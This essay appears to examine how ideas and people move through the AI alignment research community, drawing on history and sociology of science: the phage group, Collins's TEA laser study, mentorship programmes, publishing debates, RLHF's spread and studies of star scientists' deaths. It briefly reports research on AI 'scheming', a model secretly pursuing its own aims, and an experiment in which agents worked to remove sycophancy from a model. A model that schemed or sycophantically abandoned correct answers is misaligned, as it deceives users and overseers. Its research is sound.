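The same test is not yet possible for alignment, because nobody knows how large the field will become. If we use papers as a rough stand-in for authors and ignore those from before 2021, the first 5% of the literature so far had appeared by about the end of 2021. If the field eventually reaches 33,000 papers, the first 5% will include everything up to the end of 2023.

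## Case histories and observation of how researchers work

Counts of papers and citations show where an idea ended up, but rarely how people acquired it. Historians and sociologists try to learn this by reconstructing cases from letters, interviews and laboratory visits. In one well-known case, researchers recruited people into a new field through personal contact, and in another they used it to pass on a skill that nobody managed to learn from a paper.

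### The phage group

In the 1940s a few researchers in the United States began using phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, to study heredity. Their leader was Max Delbrück, a physicist who had turned to biology, and the other central members were Salvador Luria and Alfred Hershey. Delbrück persuaded colleagues to work on the same few phages in the same strain of bacteria so that distant laboratories could compare results.

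From 1945 the group ran a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory on Long Island, where participants learned how the group did experiments and how it had fun. According to *Blue Skies and Bench Space*, a history of cancer research, the group wanted participants to leave as full members, or at least as converts who knew its methods, and the course was very successful.

Mullins (1972), in *The development of a scientific specialty*, traced the path from the phage group to molecular biology. His model of how specialties grow, described earlier, began with this work. In that model, the students' success leads to the move into university departments. As Harvey summarises it, students make names for themselves, one institution can no longer contain the new approach, and the cluster disperses.

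A course of fixed size can't produce rapid growth by itself. If it trains 20 people a year, it trains 200 in ten years. If everyone in the field, including the recruits, also recruits one more person every four years on average, the total is about 890. Most of those people never took the course and joined through the kind of spread by contact that Crane described. A historian who wants to know whether a course started such a process has to count the people its graduates recruited.

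*Blue Skies and Bench Space* traces virtually all lines of molecular biologists in the United States back to Delbrück, Luria or Hershey. This is weaker evidence of influence than it sounds, because academic family trees branch quickly. If every researcher learned from two people, a doctoral supervisor and a later mentor, each would have eight academic ancestors three generations back. If only a quarter of that generation were phage researchers and the eight ancestors were drawn at random, about 90% of today's researchers would have at least one phage researcher among them (1 − 0.75⁸).

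The surviving accounts also favour the group. *Phage and the Origins of Molecular Biology* (Cairns, Stent and Watson, 1966) is a collection of recollections by biologists, most of whom Delbrück had influenced, made as a present for his 60th birthday. Anyone who had tried phage work and given up was unlikely to contribute. Molecular biology also had other roots. In 1941 George Beadle and Edward Tatum published a method for producing mutants of a bread mould, which gave biologists a general way to investigate genes without using phages.

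The phage group looks a little like a school in Crane's sense, since it had a single leader and a course meant to win converts. But it drew in physicists, and its methods spread to ordinary departments alongside those of Beadle and Tatum. So a course that teaches people to think like its organisers can be part of an open field, as long as its graduates go on to work with others.

### Mentorship programmes

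MATS and ARENA are the closest equivalents in alignment. Transformer reports that applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, and that the programme is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. A mentor can tell a newcomer things that rarely appear in a paper, such as which experiments failed and which published results don't hold up. The mentor can also introduce the newcomer to colleagues, so one place on a programme may create several ties.

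MATS turns away most applicants, so it selects people who would probably have done well anyway, and their later success would not show that the programme taught them much. When graduates met their collaborators is more informative. If they mostly met through MATS, the programme does connect researchers, but if they already knew each other, it may only have paid them to work together.

Programmes can also affect what established researchers study. In 2024, Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, and Sarah Wiegreffe described how academics in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, had taken up mechanistic interpretability. "Students need advisors," they wrote. "Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." On this account, students brought the subject to their supervisors, whereas Delbrück's course mainly passed a subject from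 leaders to newcomers. Crane's model allows for leaders influencing newcomers but barely covers the reverse.

### The TEA laser

A transversely excited atmospheric (TEA) laser sends an electric pulse across a gas at ordinary air pressure. Physicists in Quebec built the first one, and laboratories in the United States and Britain wanted copies. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) studied how those laboratories got them. He later recalled in Physics Today's *Q&A* that he had wanted to trace the knowledge from Quebec through American laboratories into British ones.

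Collins found that nobody built a working laser from written sources alone, or by talking only to a "middle man" who had never built one. The laboratories that succeeded had all learned something crucial through direct contact with people who had already built a working laser, though some laboratories with such contact still failed.

One difficulty was the length of the wire between the laser's top electrode and a large capacitor, which stores electric charge. The circuit diagram showed the connection but not how long it could be. Someone working from the diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench and run a wire up to the electrode, while someone who had visited a working laser would build a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

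The length matters because a longer wire has more inductance, which slows changes in the current. For a given capacitor, the time the pulse takes is roughly proportional to the square root of the inductance. If the wire accounts for most of the inductance, making it nine times as long makes the pulse take about three times as long. At atmospheric pressure, a slow pulse tends to collapse into a spark instead of spreading evenly through the gas, and the laser does not fire.

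This is the standard example of tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people pass on through personal contact and find hard to write down. Collins had not heard the term when he wrote the paper. He added it after a referee pointed out that the philosopher Michael Polanyi had already written about the idea. He later had mixed feelings about the label, because he had been thinking about how a shared way of doing things spreads, while Polanyi was more concerned with personal understanding and instinct.

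The wire is also an awkward example, since anyone who knows that its length matters can explain it in a sentence. Much of what researchers learn through contact may likewise be possible to write down, but missing from the paper because the author didn't realise readers needed it. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) described how Western laboratories took about 20 years to repeat Russian measurements of how long a piece of sapphire keeps vibrating. He blamed at least some of the delay on tacit knowledge, but suggested that adding a little more detail to experimental reports could help others repeat the results.

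If Collins is right about middle men, the surveys described earlier overstate what people can learn through a network. News can travel through the indirect ties that Coleman's method counts, but the ability to build a laser apparently could not. Collins also argued in 1974 that the social circles sociologists had mapped probably did not match the groups of scientists who shared a way of working. In the earlier example, Esther could tell the alignment researchers that the cryptographers had a new technique, but unless she had used it herself, they would still need to talk to Farid.

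The laser case shows that knowledge in a respectable science can spread mainly through personal contact, and defenders of alignment theory could argue that it spreads the same way. But Collins could tell whether someone had acquired the knowledge, because a laser either fires or doesn't. A theorist who feels they understand the problem after a month with a colleague has not passed a comparable test. To use Collins's argument, defenders would need to name something that people with the right contacts can do and careful readers of the same posts can't.

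A researcher who learns a technique on a visit can still cite the paper that introduced it. Tacit knowledge therefore explains why citations are not enough to pass on a skill, but not why they would be missing.

### Four sites of a shared culture

No published study appears to follow alignment researchers as closely as Collins followed the laser builders. The nearest is *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, which Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Mona Wang published in *First Monday* in April 2024. They asked how the AI safety community forms and sustains itself, and examined four places where this happens.

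Ahmed and her colleagues examined four activities in the alignment community: online community-building, through forums and career advice that steers people towards the field; forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive; safety research papers; and prize competitions for work on the community's problems. They concluded that several overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the long-term future had merged into one epistemic community because they shared values and methods of producing knowledge.

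The paper opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, finds the forums and takes a job building language models. In the evenings the student reads safety papers online. According to the paper, many real people take a similar path. The path starts with a social group, as Crane would expect, but much of the rest involves reading public material by strangers, and the student could complete it without seeing a private draft.

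All four sites are largely public, so the study shows how the community attracts and trains people better than it shows who shapes its research. Princeton CITP, the technology policy centre where Ahmed and her co-authors worked together, mentioned a second project, then in progress, on the working practices of people in alignment. Such a study would come closer to showing how drafts change or why teams drop projects.

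Ahmed described the background to the paper in a podcast interview transcribed in Hendrix's *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024). The team started in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was putting large sums into the area through his FTX Future Fund. She said some of the money paid for computer science professors to skip a semester of teaching, and that they saw it as an ordinary grant and didn't ask about the ideas behind it. She also kept meeting people wearing effective altruism merchandise who told her they didn't agree with all the ideas but really liked the community.

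Both observations complicate the claim that shared values hold the group together. The professors had taken its money without adopting its outlook, which fits the account that funders steer the field. The people wearing the merchandise had stayed because they enjoyed each other's company, so they fit a social network better than a community of belief. These are anecdotes, but they suggest that an analyst should record values, friendships and funding separately, because a person can have any one without the others.

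Researchers' values may be hard to measure. Ahmed said that she and some colleagues had seen forum users advise one another to play down or leave out a project's connection to effective altruism. If that is common, researchers' public profiles would not show all the values they share, and a test that compared ties within and across value groups would put some people in the wrong group.

Ahmed is a critic of the community, and her paper appeared in a special issue about ideology and power in AI. The issue's editors said some contributors had struggled to publish elsewhere because reviewers found their work too negative. This is a reason to check her interpretation, but anyone can look at the forums, forecasts, papers and prizes that she and her colleagues describe.

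### Friends, neighbours and funders

Transformer's report on insularity describes researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area who have close friends, colleagues and partners in their own office or at a leading AI company. Some live with, date and socialise online only with others in the same circles. Funders and researchers often work in the same few buildings in a handful of cities, two of which, Berkeley and San Francisco, are 13 miles apart.

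Price and Crane described researchers who lived far apart and had to travel or write to stay in touch. People who share an office or a house are more like what Mullins called a cluster. Alignment may have both, with clusters in the Bay Area and London and a smaller number of people who link them. If so, a study done in Berkeley alone would overestimate how closely connected the whole field is.

The report also shows how money and friendship overlap. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies. It has also hired people from two funders, Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy, and from 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice. METR grew out of Paul Christiano's research centre, and Christiano is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. People in the field told the reporter that they generally handled such conflicts of interest in good faith.

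Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses, which could have made the reporter go easy on the donor or the groups it supports. Much of the article is critical of them, so the funding probably hasn't made the field look more insular than it is. A larger problem is that the article doesn't count friendships, hires or grants. It is good evidence that these overlaps exist, but not of how common they are or whether other small fields have fewer.

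Hiring acquaintances also affects the shape of the network. Altair, who told the reporter how much easier it was to hire people he already knew, was choosing members of a small research team called Dovetail. Suppose a team can hire either an acquaintance or a stranger, each with ten contacts in the field. If the team already knows eight of the acquaintance's contacts, the acquaintance adds two new ones, while the stranger might add ten. The acquaintance can start work sooner, but the stranger is more likely to hear about something the team has missed.

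### The argument over publishing

Krueger's 2023 post is a stylised version of a few conversations he had with safety researchers outside both universities and the big AI companies, so it is weak evidence of how most of the field thinks. One excuse for not publishing was that everyone worth talking to was already a colleague. This worried Krueger because people the researchers didn't know might have useful expertise. He also suggested, cynically by his own description, that not publishing forces anyone who wants to work on the subject to come and talk to insiders, and spares those insiders competition from better-qualified outsiders.

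Several readers disputed the idea of a moat. One pointed out that anyone can follow a link to the Alignment Forum, whereas many academic journals charge for access. Another thought that keeping an idea off the academic record made it easier to steal. Krueger replied that he was describing the effect of what people did, not accusing anyone of bad motives.

Steven Byrnes, who predicted in the same discussion that good ideas would "trickle out", wrote the fullest defence of not publishing. He separated three activities: working things out, explaining them to people already worried about AI, and explaining them to machine-learning researchers. He thought safety researchers in computer science departments were constantly doing the last of these, and that the community was, if anything, doing slightly too much of it. He compared alignment to climate modelling, where specialists spend most of their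 time improving models with other specialists, in their own jargon.

Byrnes offered himself as an example. He had worked on alignment full-time for two years without publishing a peer-reviewed paper on it. Much of his work drew on neuroscience, and he wrote posts for neuroscientists, emailed them questions about their papers and sometimes asked for comments before he posted. He was confident that more of them knew his ideas than would have if he had spent the same time on journal articles. A few authors had told him he might be the first person, apart from their collaborators and referees, to read their paper closely.

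David Manheim, who writes for both journals and the forums, replied that Byrnes was unusually proactive, and that the typical member of the community would do far better to engage with outsiders as actively as Byrnes did. He wrote that engaging with outsiders without peer-reviewed papers was fine, but unusual and in many ways harder than publishing them, and that early-career researchers would struggle to be taken seriously without a clearer record. He said that peer-reviewed work forced him to think more clearly, and that researchers can easily believe they are making progress when a referee would quickly show that their work is incomplete or repeats something they never read.

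Manheim also argued that Byrnes was considering the wrong tradeoff, because publication is a public good. Suppose turning a post into a paper takes its author 100 hours and saves 80 strangers two hours each. The field gains a net 60 hours, but the author loses 100 and may reasonably decide not to bother. Byrnes could answer that his estimate already included the benefit to others, and that few papers have 80 attentive readers. The disagreement depends largely on how many outsiders read each kind of work, and neither of them had data on that.

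For the invisible college model, Byrnes's example is more useful than the argument about motives. He maintains ties to another field through private messages, much as Price described. But he also says he makes a deliberate effort to create these ties, and Manheim's reply implies that most of his colleagues don't. One person's emails can't show whether alignment as a whole has many ties to outsiders.

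Opinion later moved towards Krueger. A participant who agreed with him wrote that the plan had always been to do the research first and explain it to the world when the time was right, and that the time had come. Another participant saw a significant shift towards academic publishing in the two years after the post.

### From human preferences to commercial chatbots

Learning from human preferences, the basis of RLHF, is the clearest example of an idea that passed from alignment research into company practice. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Christiano and four co-authors discussed how to train a system when people can check only a small part of what it does. A year later, Christiano, Amodei and four others described a method for doing so in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*.

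In this method, a person watches two short clips of a system's behaviour and picks the better one. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each clip a score. If the scores are s₁ and s₂, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first clip is

1 / (1 + e^(−(s₁ − s₂)))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. The system then practises behaviour that the reward model scores highly. In the 2017 experiments it learned to play video games and move simulated robots, although people judged less than 1% of what it did.

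OpenAI applied the method to language models in 2019, to summarising text in 2020 and to following instructions in early 2022. That November it released ChatGPT, which it had trained in much the same way. Anthropic and DeepMind also published work on chat assistants trained on human preferences in 2022. Over the same period, several researchers who had worked on the 2017 paper changed jobs.

| Author | Employer in 2017 | Later moves |
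|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI | Alignment Research Center in 2021, then the US government |
| Dario Amodei | OpenAI | Co-founded Anthropic in 2021 |
| Jan Leike | DeepMind | OpenAI in 2021, Anthropic in 2024 |
| Shane Legg | DeepMind | Stayed at DeepMind |

Tom Brown, another co-author, also co-founded Anthropic. Jacob Hilton studied reinforcement learning at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, according to Transformer. He co-wrote OpenAI's 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions and now runs the Alignment Research Center.

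We can't tell from this case whether the idea spread through people or through publications, because every early adopter had access to both. All three companies that published early chat assistants of this kind employed at least one author of the 2017 paper. All three could also read that paper, and by 2022 OpenAI had published detailed accounts of how it had applied the method to language models.

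A company with no such author would be a better test. Meta employed none of the six and used the method for its Llama 2 models in 2023. But by then it could draw on six years of papers and hire engineers who had used the method elsewhere. Collins could separate the effect of papers from that of personal contact because he knew of laboratories that had the papers but not the contact, and had failed. Companies rarely announce that they couldn't get a training method to work.

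How much of the idea came from the alignment community is also debatable. Christiano had written online about training AI on human approval since about 2014, which supports the view that informal writing came first. But academics outside the community had already published methods for learning from people's preferences, and the 2017 paper built on them. So this was partly ordinary machine-learning research, in which researchers read earlier work and scaled it up.

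In this case, the main idea appeared in a paper within a few years, its inventors kept publishing as they moved between companies, and later authors cited them. This is what Price's model predicts, and it does not support the claim that alignment ideas spread without leaving citations. Defenders of more theoretical work would need a different example to support that claim.

### Groupthink and rediscovery

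Critics of the community's insularity accuse it of groupthink, where people agree because their friends do, and of rediscovery, where people repeat work they haven't read. A researcher could do either without the other, so the two accusations need different evidence.

The best-known accusation of groupthink concerns research on "scheming", in which an AI model secretly pursues its own aims. In 2025 Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compared this research with 1970s attempts to teach apes language, in which confirmation bias misled researchers who wanted to believe the animals were talking. They noted that a small, overlapping set of authors from one close community had written most of the papers that claimed to find scheming. They took the risk of scheming seriously and argued that this was a reason for more rigour.

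Agreement among friends is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers, and a standard formula shows by how much. If n people each make an estimate and their errors have correlation ρ, their average is only as reliable as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent people. With a correlation of 0.5, the average of ten people's estimates is about as reliable as that of 1.8 independent people. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interview study of how people in the field saw its future, addressed part of this problem by asking participants to answer from their own understanding rather than defer to others. But that instruction can't remove beliefs that people absorbed from the same forum years ago.

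People in the alignment community disagree publicly about important matters. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote that the rush into mechanistic interpretability was "misguided" and blamed it on the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated funders. Google DeepMind has since pulled back from some of its work on the subject. If Hendrycks is right about the cause, the rush supports the view that employers and funders steer the field more than it supports the view that friends persuade each other.

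Two complaints provide more direct evidence of rediscovery. Researchers in natural language processing complained that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability did not engage with mainstream academic venues, and so tended to "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods. In the discussion of Krueger's post, an outsider who had read the forums for years similarly complained that users were applying the mathematics of complex systems to language models as though nobody had thought of it before. Crane's model predicts many ties to other fields, and people with such ties should hear about this overlap early.

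Technical researchers may ignore sociologists for the same reasons whether they work in a university department or at an alignment organization in Berkeley. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), a study of experts in both AI safety and AI ethics, found that technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less often and were more likely to undervalue research that collects data from people. It attributed the differences mainly to incompatible ideas about knowledge and unfamiliarity with the methods.

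The usual defence is speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who thinks even the fastest conferences take too long, told Transformer that three months at the frontier was like three years elsewhere. Someone who expects human-level AI within two years has a good reason to skip a conference, but not to skip looking for earlier work. A one-week literature search before a 13-week project saves time on average if it has more than a 1 in 13 chance (about 8%) of finding that somebody has already done the project.

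A better argument for close ties is that they build trust, which helps at least with difficult experiments. In the sapphire case, Collins emphasised personal contact and the sources of trust between scientists. People will spend longer trying to repeat a hard measurement if they believe the original team was competent. But trust can also make colleagues less inclined to check each other's work. Navaie proposed a code of practice to encourage independent checks, and treated adopting it as a coordination problem because whoever goes first is at a disadvantage while competitors publish sooner.

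This evidence supports the charge of rediscovery more strongly than the charge of groupthink, though the rediscovery charge rests on complaints and nobody has counted duplicated projects. Groupthink is plausible but harder to establish, because people who share the same evidence also tend to agree. To show groupthink, an outsider would have to find cases in which members kept a belief after learning of good evidence against it.

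### How far a single case can go

Case studies are good at showing that something can happen. Collins needed only a few laboratories to show that competent physicists could fail when they relied on written sources alone. A case can also establish the order of events, which can rule out some explanations. For example, if a company adopted an idea before it hired the idea's author, the hire can't explain the adoption.

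Case histories are much worse at showing how often something happens. Historians wrote about the phage group because it succeeded, and Harvey notes that in Mullins's view most groups do not. Suppose 10 of 100 groups that run a summer course start new fields, and so do 10 of 100 groups without a course. A historian who studied only the successful groups with courses would find ten stories in which the course seems essential, although it made no difference.

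A case history can still correct a network map. In *Knowledge and structures of scientific growth*, Chubin and Studer studied work from 1970 to 1974 on reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Researchers hoped it would explain how viruses cause cancer. Chubin and Studer collected 656 articles and mapped their co-authorship and citations. Large laboratories at the US National Cancer Institute stood out, but the maps alone could not explain why the area grew as it did.

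The National Cancer Institute had a generous programme of contracts for research into viruses as a cause of cancer. The contracts paid for articles that other researchers cited, and the greater visibility helped the institute ask Congress for more money. The original discovery of reverse transcriptase had come from Howard Temin and David Baltimore, whose background was in basic research on viruses. Someone who saw only a map of the citations could have mistaken the best-funded laboratories for the intellectual leaders of an invisible college.

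The same mistake would be easy to make in alignment, where a few donors and companies pay for much of the work. To explain the growth of mechanistic interpretability, a historian would need the dates of grants and job offers as well as the dates of conversations. Personal influence probably mattered more if researchers changed subject before the money arrived than if they waited for a funding call.

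## Deaths, closures and experiments that change who meets whom

Surveys can't establish whether contacts make researchers more productive, because productive people also attract contacts. A better test needs researchers who gained or lost contacts for reasons unrelated to their own talent or plans. Economists have used sudden deaths, a political purge and a hurricane for this purpose, and a few have assigned meetings by lottery.

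A before-and-after comparison can misstate the effect of a scientist's death, because her co-authors' output might have changed anyway. Suppose a biologist dies unexpectedly, and her co-authors go from 5 papers a year each to 4.8. Over the same years, similar biologists who lost no co-author go from 5 to 5.2, perhaps because journals expanded. The estimated effect of the death is then a loss of 0.4 papers a year per co-author, twice the drop in the co-authors' own output. This method, difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount if nobody had died. That is more plausible if their output followed similar trends beforehand.

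### Losing a star co-author

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, working paper 2008, journal article 2010) studied the co-authors of 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger and still active in research. It followed 5,267 co-authors on the faculties of US medical schools, an average of 47 for each scientist who died. It matched 96% of these co-authors to a scientist of similar career age and output whose own eminent co-author had lived.

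They counted each person's papers, giving more weight to frequently cited journals, and fitted a model of the form

expected output = e^(βD + age effect + year effect + pair effect)

D is 1 for a co-author after the star's death and 0 before it. The other terms control for career age, calendar year and anything about a particular co-author and star that stays the same over time. The estimate of β was −0.086, and e^(−0.086) is about 0.918, so output fell by about 8%. Excluding papers written with the star, it fell by about 5%.

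The loss took three or four years to become clear and showed no sign of reversing, so grief is an unlikely explanation. Unfinished joint projects can't explain much of it either, since the average co-author had last published with the star nine years earlier.

Azoulay and colleagues then examined what the star had supplied. Co-authors did not lose significantly more if the star had sat on a grant panel or had trained them, which counts against the idea that stars mainly provide money and favours. Working at the same institution made no significant difference either. Co-authors did lose significantly more if they worked on the same subject as the star. The coefficients imply a loss of about 17% for the quarter whose topics overlapped most with the star's, compared with 6.5% for the rest. (The paper gives 12.2% for the first group, which seems to be only the extra loss.) Co-authors who had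 only ever appeared with the star in the middle of long author lists, and may barely have known them, had no net loss.

This looks like the group that Price and Crane described, held together by a subject and some personal acquaintance, and Azoulay and colleagues call it an invisible college. But one result fits the model poorly. If brokers matter as much as the seventh prediction implies, losing a star who connected many other people should do more damage than losing one who didn't. Azoulay and colleagues measured how much a star connected others using betweenness, the share of the shortest chains between other scientists that pass through a given person. Esther, the broker in the earlier example, has high betweenness. Co-authors of the stars with the highest betweenness lost only about 3% more than the others, with a margin of error from 11% more to 6% less. The network also contained only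 elite scientists, so it would miss someone like Esther who linked less prominent teams.

### How a college keeps people out

A group can help its members and still hold back its field. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin followed topics instead of people. They took 452 eminent life scientists who had died while still active and defined a small subfield around each paper the scientist's laboratory published in the last five years of the scientist's life. They used software to find the papers closest to it in title, abstract and keywords, regardless of author. A paper on yeast spores from the laboratory of Ira Herskowitz, who died in 2003, yielded 72 related articles. Azoulay and colleagues compared the resulting 3,076 subfields with 31,142 subfields of eminent scientists who had not died.

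After a star scientist died, the star's collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, relative to the comparison group, and everyone else published 8.6% more. The increase outweighed the loss because collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers. In a subfield with 100 papers, collaborators would write about two fewer and everyone else nearly eight more. The estimated overall rise of 5.2% was too imprecise to rule out no change.

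Most of the new papers came from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They worked on its central questions, but cited newer work from other subjects and rarely built on the star's papers. The increase was largest among papers that later became highly cited.

The stars apparently had not blocked anyone directly. In their last five years, only three of the 452 had sat on NIH grant review panels, and another three had edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think the prospect of challenging a leading figure was enough to put outsiders off.

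Suppose a chemist has a method that could help with either of two problems. A famous scientist and a dozen close collaborators dominate work on the first. They hear one another's results months before publication, and one of them would probably referee her paper. Nobody has turned her away, but she chooses the second problem, partly because the private exchange that saves the group's members time deters her.

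A star scientist's group may keep deterring outsiders after the star dies. Fewer outsiders seemed to enter subfields where the remaining researchers often wrote papers together, or where the star's collaborators sat on grant panels. But many of these differences were not statistically significant, and they are only correlations, since close-knit subfields may differ from others in many ways.

The two studies of deaths are compatible. Collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the star's subfields, while the total output of co-authors in the earlier study fell by 5 to 8%. The samples differ, but the gap suggests that many collaborators moved to other subjects instead of publishing less.

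Letting outsiders in also has a downside, since the newcomers' total output did not rise and they wrote these papers in place of others. Azoulay and colleagues add that some gatekeeping may help a field in its infancy, because researchers who share assumptions and methods can build on each other's work. Defenders of alignment theory could use that argument, but they would have to concede the critics' point that the field is insular.

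### Dismissals in Nazi Germany

In April 1933 the Nazi government passed a law to expel Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which included most German professors. Within two years universities had lost 13.6% of their physicists, 13.1% of their chemists and 18.3% of their mathematicians. Some departments lost several outstanding people, while others lost nobody.

In *Peer effects in science*, Waldinger (2012) used records of all German universities from 1925 to 1938 to compare the scientists who remained. He found no sign that losing colleagues in the same department made them less productive, even when those colleagues had been very good. German science was still harmed, because many of its best researchers had gone.

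In an earlier draft, *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger (2009) estimated that losing a co-author of average quality, by contrast, reduced a scientist's productivity by about 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry. Mathematicians wrote too few joint papers for him to estimate the effect. Many of these co-authors worked at other universities, as members of an invisible college would.

The German and American results therefore agree more than they first appear to. Losing a collaborator harmed scientists' work in both countries, and having shared a workplace with the lost person made no measurable difference in either. Scientists who stayed in Germany may have gained from the vacancies, which could have hidden a loss, but Waldinger checked for changes in incentives and funding and found that they were unlikely to explain his results.

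The results differ for old partnerships. In Germany, the loss fell entirely on people who had published with the dismissed scientist in the previous four years. In the American study, people whose last joint paper with the scientist who died was more than three years old lost almost as much as the rest. This may be because most of the dismissed scientists were still alive, and former partners could write to them even after they fled abroad. If so, the German case is the better guide to alignment, where people usually leave an organisation but can still be reached.

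Shared workplaces may matter more to newcomers. Another version of *Peer Effects in Science* reports that the quality of a department's professors was very important for its doctoral students, but not for the other professors. Students have few contacts elsewhere, so they depend on colleagues in their department. By the same reasoning, closing a shared alignment office should hurt someone who has just finished MATS more than a researcher with ten years of contacts.

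Closing an office could also change more than productivity. In 2022 Daniel Carmody and colleagues reported on the email network of a large North American university during the Covid lockdown, when researchers stopped working in the same buildings. They estimated that the network lost more than 4,800 weak ties, or links between its distant parts, over 18 months. Some returned when people came back part-time. A count of papers would not show this change, because someone can publish as much as before while hearing less from outside their own group.

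### Missed meetings and meetings by lottery

Deaths and dismissals end existing contacts. *Lost in the Storm* (Campos, Lopez de Leon and McQuillin, 2018) tests whether meeting people creates new ones. It uses the 2012 annual meeting of the American Political Science Association (APSA), which the association cancelled with less than 48 hours' notice as Hurricane Isaac approached New Orleans. The programme was already complete, so the three economists knew who would have been there.

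The research covered 17,468 academics, according to The Iceberg's summary, *Lost in the Storm*. Times Higher Education's *Lost in the storm*, which reported on a presentation of the work, says the people due to attend the conference should have written 624 joint papers afterwards but wrote 548, a shortfall of 12%. The loss was greatest among people whose institutions were far apart and whose research was closely related. Conferences also appear to help people find better-suited co-authors and publish with them in higher-ranked journals.

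Price expected potential partners who live far apart and study the same problem to meet through visits and small conferences. Most of them could still meet at other events, so the 12% is the effect of losing one meeting, and losing them all would presumably have a larger effect. APSA (2012) quoted its leaders calling the cancellation a particular problem for members without tenure, which fits the German evidence that junior researchers have fewer other ways to meet partners.

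In *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations* (2017), Kevin Boudreau and colleagues used a lottery to assign researchers interested in a Harvard Medical School grant competition to 90-minute sessions where they exchanged ideas. Attending the same session raised two researchers' chance of applying for a grant together from 0.16% to 0.28%.

That is a 75% increase, but from a very low base. A session of 40 people contains 780 pairs, so at this rate it would produce about one extra joint application. The benefit was larger for people in the same specialty, even though they worked for the same institution and could easily have looked each other up. A lottery decided who met, so the effect can't come from sociable or ambitious people choosing to attend.

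Several of the same researchers extended this work in *Engineering serendipity* (2021), led by Jacqueline Lane. They used electronic badges to record who talked to whom at a medical research symposium, and followed 15,817 pairs of scientists for six years. Pairs who talked and had partly overlapping interests learned more from each other's work and wrote more papers together. But pairs from the same field cited each other several times less often after they had talked.

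This is the most useful experimental result for defenders of alignment theory because it shows that contact can reduce citation between people who work on similar things, which counts against the prediction that people who exchange ideas will cite each other more. But the researchers interpreted it as a sign of competition, and a brief meeting at a symposium is very different from years of sharing drafts. The result doesn't explain why friends with a common cause would not cite each other.

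### A findings board for AI agents

An August 2026 experiment tested a shared channel with AI agents in place of people. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked teams of five agents to fix a flaw in a small language model. In this part of the study the flaw was sycophancy, where a model gives up a correct answer to agree with the user. Each agent proposed a training method, ran it, and posted the result and code to a forum that the other four could read.

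The score measured roughly how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result a method closed. The agents closed 23.3% of the gap with the forum and 17.1% in a run without it.

Chen and colleagues call the result suggestive because they ran each condition only once. In another test, removing the agents' literature review lowered the score from 29.4% to 20.7%. The score before any removal was 23.3% in the forum test and 29.4% in this one, a six-point difference that is about as large as the forum's apparent effect. The two tests may have used different settings, but the difference could also be luck.

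Even a reliable effect would show little about human researchers. The agents were copies of one model, had no careers or friendships to protect, and could not choose which colleagues to talk to. The forum was also open to the whole team, so removing it was more like shutting down a preprint server than breaking up an invisible college.

### Four breaks in alignment

The alignment community has had at least four sudden changes of its own since late 2022.

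| Break | What people lost | What else was changing |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, November 2022 | Grants | ChatGPT appeared less than three weeks later |
| MIRI's turn from technical research, January 2024 | An employer for its kind of theory | MIRI had already given up on an earlier research programme |
| Closure of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, April 2024 | An employer and a shared office | A hiring freeze had been shrinking the institute since 2020 |
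| End of OpenAI's Superalignment team, May 2024 | Two leaders and a promised share of computing power | Rival companies were recruiting safety researchers |

The five accounts of the community predict different consequences of a death or closure. If the community has an invisible college, an agenda would survive by moving along existing contacts, and the people left behind would lose touch with other groups. In an ordinary machine-learning specialty, strangers could continue the work from published papers. Members of a school would follow their leader or stop. Members of an epistemic community would look for any employer who shares their concerns, even if they had to work on different problems. If employers and funders are in charge, researchers would change topics when the source of their salary changed.

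The FTX bankruptcy comes closest to separating the effect of money from the effect of contact. FTX's Future Fund had given about $32 million to AI safety in 2022, including $18.7 million in grants that named the recipient. When FTX went bankrupt, recipients lost expected money and some had to return what they already had, but they kept their friends. If researchers who had relied on FTX changed topics while their close contacts kept working on the same ones, that would support the funding account.

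But losing funding can also close a place where people meet. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong and had taken FTX money, closed a shared office in Berkeley in March 2023. Habryka and a colleague also cited doubts about the community's effect on the world as a reason for closing it. Constellation stayed open in the same city, which gave displaced members another place to go.

AI safety preprints more than doubled in 2023, the year after FTX collapsed. The release of ChatGPT in the same month as the collapse is a better explanation for the increase than any benefit from the bankruptcy. Because the two events coincided, a count of papers can't show what harm, if any, the bankruptcy did.

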